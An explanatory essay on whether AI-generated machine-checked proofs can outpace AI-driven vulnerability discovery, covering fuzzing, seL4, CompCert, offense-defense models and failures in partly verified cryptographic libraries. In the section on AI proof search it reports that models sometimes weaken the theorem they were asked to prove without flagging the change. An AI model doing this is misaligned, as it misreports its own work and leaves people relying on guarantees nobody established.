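# Can AI-Written Proofs of Software Correctness Outpace AI Vulnerability Discovery?

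## What are the two sides of the race, and what would winning mean?

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking the proof, that a program meets a written specification for every input. Vulnerability discovery means searching for flaws that an attacker can use to make software do something its owner forbids. For decades both were slow work for specialists. AI models have made it cheap to find such flaws and turn them into attacks, and since 2025 they have also made it much cheaper to prove that a program is free of certain flaws. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, a 2026 essay from Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, is based on the hope that security will come to depend on proving that vulnerabilities are absent rather than on rushing to repair the next one.

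### From the mistake to the installed patch

A server program might have a function that copies part of an incoming message into a buffer, a reserved stretch of memory, that is 64 bytes long. The message includes the number of bytes to copy, n. The programmer expects short messages, so the code doesn't check n. The function works correctly when n is 64 or less, but when n is larger, it writes past the end of the buffer and overwrites whatever the program keeps there.

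The effect of writing past the end of an array depends on the neighbouring memory and on the compiler. *CompCert* (Leroy, Blazy and colleagues, 2016), a paper on the compiler of that name, gives the example of a line of code that writes a third number to an array with room for two. The extra number may land in unused padding, and the program ends normally. It may overwrite the return address, which tells the processor where to continue after the function, and execution then jumps to the wrong place. Or the compiler may delete the line because it has no use. Such a mistake can therefore go unnoticed for years.

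A missing length check left FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, open to attack. According to the security advisory that FreeBSD (2026) published on 26 March, a routine that checks a signature in network packets copied a portion of each packet into a buffer without checking that it fitted. An attacker who could send packets to the machine's file server could run code in the kernel, the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. The advisory credits the discovery to Nicholas Carlini using Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. flyingpenguin's critical commentary, *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, traces the code back to 2000 and points out that MIT fixed its own copy in 2007, a year before FreeBSD imported the unfixed version. It concludes that the model merely retrieved a known fix. That may be so, but the flaw still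 left servers open to attack, and most of the security flaws found each year are variants of known patterns, according to an account of how AI affects the life of a vulnerability by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

Testers often find such mistakes by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. For the 64-byte buffer, they write a test harness, a small program that calls the copying function in one particular way. The fuzzer then tries values such as n = 3, n = 70 and n = 5,000 until one crashes the program. A value of 65 may do no visible harm, because the extra byte can fall into padding. A crash proves that the flaw exists, but a million harmless runs show only that those inputs do no harm in the kind of call the harness makes. AI models now do much of the work around the fuzzer. CSET describes models that write the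 harnesses, run the fuzzer, interpret the crashes and propose repairs.

To turn a crash into an exploit, a working input or program that uses the vulnerability, the attacker has to work out which of the extra bytes overwrite the return address, what to write there, and how to get around defences such as the random placement of programs in memory. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview wrote a complete exploit for FreeBSD's file server on its own.

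Under coordinated disclosure, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes it, a well-meaning finder tells the software's maintainers privately and gives them time to release a fix before the details become public. The fix, or patch, is a change to the code. In the example, it takes one line, which rejects the message if n exceeds 64. CSET warns against "patching the exploit", where the programmer blocks only the route that the known attack took and leaves the underlying mistake open to other attacks.

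The last step is installation, which maintainers can only ask machine owners to do. FreeBSD released corrected code for every supported version, but each machine remained vulnerable until its owner fetched the update and rebooted.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of how far the flaws found by its models in open-source software have travelled along this path. On 2 November 2026 it stood as follows:

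| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Not every row is a subset of the one above it, because 3,225 of the reports went directly to maintainers without the outside review. Maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. The last row lags behind the others because patches take time, and it counts released fixes whether or not anyone has installed them. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how fast it can disclose what its models find.

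### From the specification to the checked proof

A proof about the copying function starts with a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. Here the specification could be that, for every message, the function writes only to the 64 bytes of the buffer.

The next step is to model the program. Proofs are about mathematical objects, and C code is text, so somebody has to define exactly what each construct of the language does to the computer's memory. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, defined this for a large part of C when they verified the seL4 operating-system kernel. They then loaded the kernel's code into Isabelle, a proof assistant, which is software for writing and mechanically checking proofs.

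The proof itself has to cover every path through the function. Suppose the programmer has added the missing check, that n cannot be negative, and that the function copies one byte at a time, with a counter i that starts at 0. On the path where n exceeds 64, the function rejects the message and writes nothing. On the other path, the following statement holds before each step of the copying:

0 ≤ i ≤ n ≤ 64

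The statement holds at the start, when i is 0. The function copies another byte only while i is less than n, so it writes to position 63 at most, the last in the buffer. Then i goes up by one, which leaves it no greater than n, so the statement still holds. By induction, no step writes outside the buffer. The argument covers every value of n, including those no fuzzer would have tried. Verifiers call such a statement an invariant. In the seL4 proof, about 80% of the properties concerned preserving invariants.

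Without the check, the proof cannot succeed, because the claim is false for n = 65. It also cannot succeed if the check is left to the functions that call this one and even one of them lacks it. However, *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on the practical barriers to verification, observes that when a proof gets stuck, the error messages often don't show whether the problem is in the code, the specification or the approach to the proof.

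People traditionally search for proofs by hand when they use a proof assistant. In Rocq (formerly Coq), the user enters short commands called tactics, each of which settles or simplifies part of what remains to be proved. The software builds a complete formal proof from these tactics, and a small separate program re-checks it (Leroy, *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*). An AI model can take over the search. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), by a researcher on verified compilers, describes a model that writes a piece of proof, runs the checker, reads the error, repairs the piece and tries again, for hours without supervision. In about four days this produced 7,800 lines of proof, comparable to a proof that had taken the researcher several months by hand.

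A proof checker applies the same test whether a person or a model wrote the proof. But a person still needs to review the theorem, because the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. The same researcher reports that models sometimes weaken the statement they are supposed to prove without flagging the change.

Even the right theorem guarantees only the property it states. A function that copies nothing never writes outside the buffer, so it meets the specification. Leroy similarly notes that a compiler that rejects every program counts as verified, although it is useless. A function could also satisfy the theorem while copying the wrong bytes, reading past the end of a message shorter than n, or accepting a message with a forged signature.

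### What the proof takes for granted

A proof's trusted base is everything it assumes without proving. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* gives the shortest list, which contains only the specification and the proof checker if a verified compiler translates the proved program. That list omits the hardware, and actual projects have had to assume more. For the seL4 kernel in 2009, Klein and colleagues assumed that the C compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and processor were all correct. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimated that 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C were verified.

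Leroy's list for CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine instructions, had four entries:

- the formal definitions of the source language and the target language
- the parts of the compiler without a proof, which were the parser, the assembler and the linker
- the tools that turned the compiler itself into a running program
- the proof assistant.

He worried least about the proof assistant and most about the definitions, because no proof can show that a formal definition of C matches the C standards and programmers' understanding of the language.

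Further work can shorten such a list. Researchers later proved CompCert's parser correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, added a proof that seL4's binary code correctly implements its C code, so the compiler no longer had to be trusted. But new projects bring new assumptions. In 2026 the Ethereum Foundation examined proofs in Lean, another proof assistant, about a system called SP1. Besides the usual assumptions, the proofs assumed that the system's memory behaves consistently and that certain lookup tables are correct. Lean also lets an author declare axioms, statements that the checker accepts without proof, so anyone who relies on a Lean proof has to look for them.

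### One property or full correctness

The theorem about the buffer is an example of memory safety, the property that a program never touches memory it should not. Memory safety is an attractive target because it means the same thing for almost every program, and because memory errors make up about 70% of all security vulnerabilities, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* Flaws that involve no memory error can be just as serious. For example, Anthropic has published a way to bypass the login of the chat program Rocket.Chat and gain administrator rights, and a way to forge a security certificate for any website and have the encryption library wolfSSL accept it.

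Functional correctness is the much stronger claim that the program does exactly what a full description of its behaviour prescribes. Klein and colleagues proved it for seL4 by refinement. They wrote an abstract description of the kernel and showed that every step the C code can take has a matching step in the description. Under the assumptions listed above, this means that the kernel never crashes, that no request can send it into an endless loop, and that a malicious program cannot subvert it with an oversized or malformed request. The description is shorter than the code and easier to reason about, but people wrote it, and Klein and colleagues concede that the proof does not guarantee that the description matches what users expect. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites 2024 research that found ten such errors in the specifications of real libraries, including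 an encryption library from Amazon's cloud division.

The weaker claim is still needed even when the stronger one holds. CompCert preserves a C program's meaning when compiling it, but a program that writes out of bounds has no defined meaning. *The structure of CompCert*, from AbsInt, which sells the compiler, therefore excludes programs with such errors from the guarantee.

### What a proof cost before AI

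Klein and colleagues needed 2.2 person-years to design and write the seL4 kernel, which has roughly 10,000 lines, and about 20 to prove it correct. Of those 20, 11 went into the proof itself and nine into languages, tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. They expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six person-years. The proof was 200,000 lines long, more than 20 lines for each line of C. Trustworthy Systems gives a total of about 25 person-years, including design, documentation and programming. Verification found 144 defects in the code, in addition to 16 already found through using the kernel and working on a second version.

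Sources differ on CompCert's size and the effort behind it because the compiler kept growing. In 2009, Leroy reported 42,000 lines and about three person-years. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) gives 50,000 lines and four person-years, and by 2016 Leroy, Blazy and colleagues counted 100,000 lines and six person-years. CompCert's developers announced in March 2026 that the compiler had qualified for a flight computer of the ATR 42/72 airliner, the first time that critical avionics software could claim certification credit for using a compiler.

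At these prices, only a few small programs received full proofs. AI has since lowered the price, so it makes sense to ask whether proofs could outpace the discovery of flaws. This question can mean three different things.

### Three meanings of "outpace"

**Proof writing improves faster than exploit finding.** Researchers can compare these two abilities of AI models by testing how large a program a model can prove correct and how well-defended a target it can break. These tests don't measure how much of the world's software anyone has proved correct.

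**Proved code grows faster than exposed code.** Exposed code is code that attackers can reach and that has no proof. The relevant measure is proof coverage, the share of a system's code and security properties that machine-checked proofs cover. Percentages can mislead because they can improve while the amount of unproved code grows. For example, a company might have a million lines of code, 10,000 of them proved. Over a year, the proved part might double to 20,000 lines while the total grows by half, to 1.5 million. Proved code would have grown twice as fast as total code in percentage terms, and coverage would have risen from 1% to 1.3%, but the company would have 490,000 more unproved lines.

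**Winning could mean that the most important systems have proofs before attackers reach them.** Each system would have its own deadline, and somebody would have to decide which systems matter most. The proved version would also have to be in use by the deadline. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for encrypted connections, but most of the world kept using OpenSSL, which is not verified.

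The answers can differ. AI could improve at writing proofs faster than at finding exploits, while companies publish unproved code faster than anyone proves it. Even if exploit finding stayed ahead of proof writing for years, a fairly small amount of proved code in the right kernels and encryption libraries could be in place before attackers broke the versions it replaced. Or the amount of proved code could multiply in new projects that few people attack, while hospitals and water plants keep running old programs that nobody has even specified.

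## Why would finished proofs favour the defender?

A defender who searches a program for flaws has to find and fix all of them, because an attacker searching the same program needs only one that the defender missed. A proof that the program has no flaws of a certain kind removes this disadvantage for that kind, since an attacker will find none however long they search. Proponents conclude that proofs could make software security defence-dominant, meaning that protecting a system would cost less than breaking it even when both sides use the same tools.

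### One missed flaw in a hundred

Suppose a program contains k flaws of some kind. The attacker finds any given flaw with probability a, and the defender fixes it first with probability d. The attacker can use the flaw only after finding it, and only if the defender hasn't fixed it, which has probability a(1 − d). The chance that the attacker ends up with at least one usable flaw is then

1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^k

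For k = 100, this gives:

| Share of flaws fixed first (d) | Attacker finds 10% of flaws (a = 0.1) | Attacker finds every flaw (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% |

A defender who fixes 90% of the flaws in time will probably lose to a mediocre attacker. Fixing 99% cuts the attacker's chance of success to about 10%, but if the attacker gets ten times better at finding flaws, that chance returns to 63%.

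The formula treats the flaws as independent. In practice, flaws with a common cause are often found together, because a programmer who has found one missing length check will look for others. In the extreme case, the defender fixes all 100 or none, the attacker finds all 100 or none, and the 63% falls to 1%.

The formula also assumes that the two searches are independent. If both sides use the same AI model and find the same flaws, the defender may already have fixed everything the attacker can find, which would reduce the attacker's chance to zero. But an attacker with a better model may find exactly the flaws the defender missed. With a = 0.1 and d = 0.9, such an attacker would almost certainly have a usable flaw.

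*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) disputes that attackers have a built-in advantage. It reports on contests in which AI agents attacked their opponents' servers while defending their own. The agents' success rates in defending and in breaking in did not differ significantly when a defence counted only if the server also stayed available. But contest servers typically have only a few planted flaws. With three flaws, a = 0.1 and d = 0.9, the formula gives the attacker a 3% chance. That chance grows with the number of flaws, and large programs have many.

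### Outspending the attacker

If defenders can only hunt for bugs, their natural response is to hunt harder. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Drew Breunig (2026) states the rule that to harden a system, its defenders must spend more tokens discovering exploits than attackers will spend exploiting them. Tokens are the units of text that AI models process and that their providers charge for. Breunig compares this to cryptocurrency mining, where the side that pays for the most computation wins, regardless of cleverness.

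Breunig's rule comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. It allowed each model 100 million tokens per attempt, which cost about $12,500 for Claude Mythos Preview. That model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and none of the models given this budget showed diminishing returns. Crosley found in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that by July 2026 the best models still made more progress when they spent more tokens. But the test is only indirect evidence for the rule, because getting through a whole network is a different task from searching one program until no flaws are left.

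The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, rejects the comparison with mining. He argues that a miner who keeps computing will eventually find a solution, but a model that keeps rereading the same code runs out of new paths to follow, and is then limited by how much it understands. His example is a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that appears only when someone combines three facts: a missing check on the start of a range, an integer overflow, and a branch of the code that runs when it shouldn't. He says a weaker model could run forever without putting them together, and he expects the advantage to go to whoever gets the better model first. This is better for defenders than Breunig's rule in that an attacker with a weaker model can't win by spending more, and worse in that a defender with a weaker model can't either.

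Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides invest more and more. In their model, a system has N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. An attacker who spends A against a defender who spends D can expect to hold this many flaws that the defender doesn't know about:

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With 100 flaws and ten units of effort on each side, the attacker can expect to find nine flaws that the defender has missed. At 50 units each the number rises to 25, at 90 it is back to nine, and at 100 it is zero. Extra effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws, but later helps the defender, who by then has also found most of the flaws the attacker finds.

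Garfinkel and Dafoe applied this to automated tools for finding flaws, which have the same effect as more investment on both sides. They expected such tools to favour attackers at first and defenders in the long run if the tools became good enough. They also thought that attackers and defenders might find more of the same flaws with automated tools than by hand, which would help the defender from the start. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that organisations benefit from the later stage only if they invest in security.

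The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, and without that assumption the defender may never catch up. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, studied both cases. Their subject is attacks on AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any list of flaws. Suppose there are N flaws, and in every round of testing the defender has at least a probability ε of finding each one that remains. If every repair works and no later change undoes it, the probability that any flaw is left after t rounds is at most

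N(1 − ε)^t

For 100 flaws and ε = 5%, the probability that any flaw remains unfixed drops below 1% after 180 rounds. This bound doesn't require the flaws or the rounds to be independent. If the list of flaws keeps growing, each flaw still gets fixed eventually, but at least one may always be open.

Even with a fixed list, a defender can use this bound only if they know ε, and nobody can measure the chance of finding a flaw that nobody has found. When a search stops turning up flaws, the defender can't tell whether it has found them all or is failing to find the rest.

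AI changes little if it helps both sides equally. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models new vulnerabilities arriving while defenders work through the old ones. Making both processes four times faster left the long-run distribution of open vulnerabilities unchanged. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models the growth of attackers around each flaw and finds that the expected total number of exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching.

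### What a proof changes

With a valid proof, k is zero for the flaws that the theorem rules out. The attacker's chance is then zero for any a and d, regardless of whether the two searches are independent or whose model is better. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the defender reaches the end of the curve for that property without having to search for the flaws one by one, because the proof can't succeed while any remain.

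Patching a vulnerability also denies it to attackers forever, as Schneier points out in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*. But a patch removes only the flaws that somebody has found, and the defender has to keep looking for the rest. Formal verification can eliminate a whole class of flaws at once, which is why *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, includes it, though it warns that verification can't eliminate every risk.

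A proof also keeps its value when attackers change their methods. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models how ordinary defensive AI becomes less effective as attackers adapt to it. If the defender is good at detecting intrusions, attackers invest in evading detection, and if the defender is good at sorting alerts, they flood it with false ones. Attackers can't make a true theorem false by adapting, so they can only look for something it doesn't cover.

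The argument also requires that proofs remain easy to check, since otherwise every user would have to trust whoever wrote them. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) describes a general pattern in which checking an answer often takes far less work than producing it. Leo de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, notes that users can export a Lean proof and check it independently. A model might spend days finding a proof, but users can check it without repeating the search.

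Schneier observes that attackers can use one discovery against many targets. Defenders can likewise spread the cost of a proof across many users, because one proof of a popular encryption library protects everyone who runs the proved version. But a proof stays finished only until programmers change the code, and then somebody has to repair the proof. Whether defenders have the advantage therefore depends on how much it costs to produce and maintain proofs, which the argument doesn't establish.

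### Buterin's case that the danger is temporary

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made the best-known version of this argument in *A Shallow Dive into Formal Verification* (May 2026). He quotes Breunig's rule as an example of the pessimism he rejects. He accepts that AI bug finding is a serious problem but considers it transitional, and he expects the balance afterwards to favour defenders more than the old one did.

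He also has a political reason for wanting proofs. If defenders had no natural advantage on the internet, he argues, security could come only from economies of scale and hunting down attackers worldwide, and everyone would depend on a few powerful organisations. Proofs would let people trust the code itself instead.

Buterin bases his optimism on proofs combined with memory-safe languages, better testing, and sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach. He also cites Mozilla's claim that bugs are finite. He expects proofs to help most where the goal is much simpler than the program. His main example is a STARK, a short cryptographic certificate that a given program turned a given input into a given output. The software that produces and checks STARKs is very complex, but its central security property can be stated in one sentence: if the checker accepts a certificate, then either the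 output is right or somebody has broken the underlying hash function.

For the rest of the world's software, Buterin expects a small "secure core", including at least part of the operating-system kernel, to have proofs. Error-prone programs, many of them written by AI, would run around it in sandboxes with as few permissions as possible. He thinks AI will increase the number of bugs in these outer programs and that people will sometimes be right to tolerate them. The prediction therefore concerns the core, and it holds only if the core can contain failures in the outer programs.

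The essay is an argument about where things will end up. It doesn't estimate how long the transition will last or what the proofs will cost.

Many of the people who make this case have a stake in it. Ethereum's programs control money that nobody can recover after a theft, so its developers badly need the approach to work. Galois, which calls proving a system correct "the last patch you need", sells formal methods, and de Moura is Lean's chief architect. These interests are a reason to be careful with their forecasts of how much proofs will cost and how widely they will be used, but not to doubt the logic or a finished proof, since anyone can check those.

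### What has to be true for the number to be zero

The claim that k is zero assumes that the theorem states the right property, the proved code is the code that runs, and the trusted base is sound. If any of these is false, the attacker has some chance of success, and spending more on the search can raise it. In the example with 100 flaws and a = 0.1, the proof is still better than fixing 99% of the flaws if the attacker has less than about a 10% chance of finding a usable gap in the theorem, the build or the assumptions. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate that chance, but there are examples of each kind of gap.

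A proof can be correct but establish the wrong property. Buterin retells a case from 1979, when Michael Rabin designed an encryption scheme with a mathematical guarantee: anyone who could work out messages from their encrypted form could also factor a certain large number, which mathematicians consider extremely hard. Ronald Rivest soon pointed out that the same feature made the scheme break under a different attack, which the theorem didn't cover. An attacker who could trick the owner into decrypting a text of the attacker's choosing could use the result to factor the number.

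Modern theorems have similar limits. Buterin shows a Lean theorem about how the messaging program Signal sets up its encryption keys. It covers a passive attacker, who listens to the exchange without changing it, and assumes that a certain mathematical problem is hard. Proving protection against an attacker who changes the messages requires another theorem. Schneier expects attackers in a world of nearly flawless code to look for loopholes, meaning things a system allows but its designers never anticipated, or to target users instead.

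Buterin concedes that no proof can fully close this gap, because nobody can write down a complete human intention for a computer to check. He suggests stating the intention in several different ways and proving that they agree. A programmer might write a fast version and a slow, readable version and prove them equivalent, or ask ten colleagues to list the properties the program should have. This makes an oversight less likely, but it doesn't help if everyone overlooks the same thing. Buterin accepts that ten provably equivalent versions of Ethereum's virtual machine could all have the same fatal flaw.

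A proof about source code does not rule out mistakes introduced when that code is translated into instructions for the processor. Buterin cites an error in CompCert-KVX, a variant of the verified CompCert compiler. The compiler wrote out the instruction "nand" as "and", which gives the opposite result. Only a rare pattern in the source code triggered the error, and somebody found it by compiling randomly generated programs.

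Yoichi Hirai avoids the problem by leaving out the compiler. In zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*, he explains that his AI agents write programs directly in assembly code, the readable form of a processor's instructions, and prove them correct in Lean. One example adds two 256-bit numbers in 30 instructions. The theorem is that if the numbers a and b are on top of the stack when the code starts, a + b has replaced them when it ends. Assembly code also lacks the kind of undefined behaviour that takes so much effort in proofs about C.

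Hirai had known about this approach for ten years but considered it too laborious until AI could write the proofs. So far the proofs cover parts of Ethereum's virtual machine, a program with an unusually precise definition.

The formal model of the processor can be wrong too. In 2011, researchers found that CompCert could generate a PowerPC instruction containing the number −44,432, which doesn't fit in the 16 bits available for it. CompCert's model of the processor set no limit on the size of that number, so the proof was valid for the model but didn't rule out this error on a real processor. The developers had assumed that the assembler would catch any numbers that were too large.

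Other assumptions concern what an attacker can observe. Someone who measures the electrical signals from a chip over hundreds of thousands of encryptions may be able to recover the secret key, even if the encryption code is perfect. Researchers have tried to prove security against such attackers, often by assuming the attacker can observe only a limited number of points in the circuit. But as Buterin notes, some real signals also reveal how a value changes from one moment to the next, which this model leaves out.

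Buterin also describes two faults in libraries from Cryspen, a company that builds verified cryptographic software. One library could produce different keys from the same input on different processors, and a malformed message could crash the other. He attributes these faults and the two CompCert errors either to code that nobody had verified or to properties that nobody had thought to specify.

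## Is one unproved part enough for the attacker?

Cryspen had proved much of its code correct, but users still ran into faults, mostly in code that had no proof. Such gaps are the main argument against relying on verification, because real systems mix proved and unproved parts, and attackers can ignore the proved ones. If a bank's encryption is flawless but its login page accepts an empty password, attackers can get in through the login page.

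### When a system is only as secure as its worst part

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguished three ways in which people's separate efforts can determine the reliability of a shared system, and illustrated them with the defence of a city:

- **Total effort:** the city has one wall, and its strength depends on the sum of the builders' work.
- **Weakest link:** the wall varies in height, and what matters is its lowest point.
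- **Best shot:** the city has several walls, and only the highest one matters.

A computer system fits the weakest-link case if attackers can reach every part, find out which is weakest, and get what they want by taking over any one of them. Strengthening any part except the weakest then achieves nothing. Varian shows that nobody gains by working harder than the least careful participant, so whoever has the least to gain relative to their costs sets the reliability for everyone. Adding participants makes the system less reliable, because each newcomer may be the least careful. That is a bad sign for programs assembled from hundreds of libraries by different authors.

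Attackers also switch targets when defenders strengthen the weakest part. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) describes how fraud in shops fell after British banks began to require a PIN instead of a signature for card payments. But criminals used copies of British cards at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, and fraud in purchases made without presenting a card rose much more than the banks had forecast.

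### Why the last few parts matter most

Suppose a system has m unproved parts, each with a 10% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, and a flaw in any part exposes the whole system. If the parts are independent, the chance that the attacker has at least one way in is

1 − 0.9^m

| Unproved parts (m) | Chance of at least one exploitable flaw |
|---|---|
| 50 | 99% |
| 25 | 93% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 5 | 41% |
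| 1 | 10% |

Proving half of the 50 parts lowers the chance only from 99% to 93%. Each proof lowers it more than the one before, from 0.06 percentage points for the first to ten for the last, so a verification project that stops halfway has reduced the risk very little. The parts left unproved are often the hardest to prove.

These figures change if a flaw in one part doesn't always expose the rest. Let r be the probability that a flaw gives the attacker access to something valuable. The formula becomes

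1 − (1 − 0.1r)^m

If r is 10%, the chance of a damaging flaw in 50 unproved parts is 39%. The chance is about the same if 45 of the parts are proved but nothing limits what the other five can reach inside the system. Proving the 45 and limiting the other five reduces it to 5%. Whether one unproved part is enough for the attacker therefore depends largely on what that part can reach.

### What went wrong in libcrux

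The best-documented failures of partly verified software come from libcrux, Cryspen's cryptographic library, and from hpke-rs, a related library for encrypting messages. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities that verification didn't catch in the two libraries. Nine were in code without proofs, and four were in specifications or proofs. Nadim Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, which audits cryptographic software.

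Kobeissi calls the line between code with checked proofs and code that people simply trust the "verification boundary", and sorts failures there into five types. One type is code whose proof nobody completed. Another, in Buterin's account, is a wrong specification or a false statement that the build system silently accepts. Buterin also blames forgotten properties. These failures need different remedies, because more proofs help against unproved code but not against a wrong specification.

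In November 2025, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda reported the libcrux fault that made keys differ between processors. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) traces the fault to an unverified fallback routine for processors without built-in instructions for the hash function SHA-3. The routine passed the wrong arguments and corrupted the hashes.

The crash on malformed messages shows how unproved code can make a program fail even when the proved code works. The verified decryption function correctly returned an error, but the unverified code that called it didn't handle the error. The correct handling was on the next line, but a programmer had disabled it.

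In hpke-rs, a counter returned to zero without warning after about 4.3 billion messages. The library then reused numbers that must never repeat, which can let an eavesdropper recover messages. The library also omitted a check that the encryption standard requires, so an attacker could send a malicious key and force the shared secret to be zero.

**Missing properties.** Cryspen co-founder Karthikeyan Bhargavan gives an example in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), his reply to the criticism. Programmers write cryptographic code so that its running time doesn't depend on the secret key, but a compiler can undo this. Cryspen doesn't prove that the compiled libcrux is safe from attackers who measure its running time.

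A theorem's assumptions can also exclude the case that contains the bug. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) describes such a theorem about SP1, which produces cryptographic certificates that a program ran correctly on a RISC-V processor. One RISC-V instruction adds two numbers to find the address of the next instruction, and must then set the last bit of the sum to zero. SP1 didn't set that bit to zero. The theorem assumed that the sum was already a multiple of four, in which case its last bit is already zero. A standard set of tests exposed the bug. Gunton expects little practical harm, because compilers almost never produce the addresses that trigger it.

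**Wrong specifications.** Bhargavan wrote in February 2026 that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. In response, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reported three errors in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to withstand quantum computers.

One error concerned rounding. ML-KEM compresses certain numbers to d bits and later expands them again. To expand a compressed number x, a program divides 3329x by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. The usual method is to add half the divisor before dividing and then drop the remainder:

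⌊(3329x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

For decompression, the specification added 1,664 instead of 2^(d−1). The constant 1,664 is correct for compression, which divides by 3,329. For d = 1 and x = 0, the specification therefore gave 832 instead of 0.

Another specification left out a conversion step, and a supporting statement in a proof claimed that 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, fit into a single bit. Checking the proofs should have exposed the errors, but by default the build system accepted the relevant proofs without checking them. The documentation still listed the module with the false statement as fully verified. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* reports that only 58.4% of the deployed ML-KEM code has proofs that are checked.

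None of these three errors gave attackers anything to exploit, because the code users ran was correct. But users believed they had a guarantee that nobody had established.

The translation from code to mathematics can introduce errors too. Cryspen's tool hax translates Rust programs into F*, a language in which a computer can check proofs. *The Verification Facade* (Symbolic Software, 2026) includes programs written to show where the translation can mislead. In one, the code sets a bit to 1, and the programmer then tells hax to assume it is 0. Anything follows from a contradiction, so F* accepted every later claim in that function. These programs are demonstrations rather than flaws in libcrux, and Symbolic Software also found that hax gives real guarantees for simple arithmetic and loops with a fixed number of steps.

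Signal uses a version of libcrux that other tools have converted into C, and the proofs do not cover this second translation step. bshastry, who compares the outputs of different post-quantum encryption libraries, traced two faults to that conversion.

### Does the record count against proofs?

Firefox and Linux use cryptographic code from HACL*, an older library that Bhargavan helped develop. Its developers generate 135,000 lines of code from verified sources and add 1,800 lines of unverified C, about 1% of the total. Over nine years of use, the developers twice found errors in the specifications, but more often users found bugs in the unverified C.

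This record supports both sides. Bhargavan reports that large verified components have stayed free of bugs, so the proofs worked where they applied. But most of the reported bugs came from the very small part of the code that was unproved, which fits the weakest-link argument. Bhargavan has an interest in the first conclusion, and Kobeissi's company has an interest in the second because it sells audits. Yet they agree that the unproved code needs careful review and testing.

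Good practice can reduce the problem. Kobeissi compared libcrux with Amazon's partly verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how well they documented what they had proved, whether they checked the proofs automatically after each change, and how clearly they told users what the proofs covered.

AI can shrink the unproved part but doesn't eliminate it. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system that wrote proofs for two libraries already in use and left the code that runs unchanged. People still had to supply the top-level specifications and a set of trusted facts. For one library, the proofs cover the portable version but not the faster versions that use special processor instructions, the kind of code that contained the libcrux fault of November 2025.

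AI may also produce more wrong specifications. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe researchers asking a model to formalise a deliberately false claim: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model wrote a theorem in which x had to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the theorem is vacuously true, for the same reason that F* accepted the contradictory program. Tolmach and Klaus also cite an AI agent that wrote formal statements of graduate-level mathematics. Lean accepted 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% of the statements had the intended meaning.

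### The case for a small proved core

Buterin's "secure core" is also an answer to the weakest-link argument, because it lets designers choose what each unproved part is able to reach.

For example, a malicious picture might exploit a flaw in a photo viewer. If the viewer runs in a sandbox that lets it read only that picture, the attacker controls a program that can't open other files or use the network. To get further, the attacker needs a second flaw, this one in the kernel that enforces the sandbox.

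Suppose 50 such programs run on a kernel, and each program and the kernel has a 10% chance of containing an exploitable flaw. The attacker needs a flaw in at least one program and another in the kernel, so the chance is

(1 − 0.9^50) × 0.1 ≈ 10%

Without the sandboxes, someone would have to prove 49 of the 50 programs to get the same result, so proving one small program protects the system more than proving dozens of large ones. Proving the kernel as well leaves the attacker only gaps in the theorem and its assumptions to exploit.

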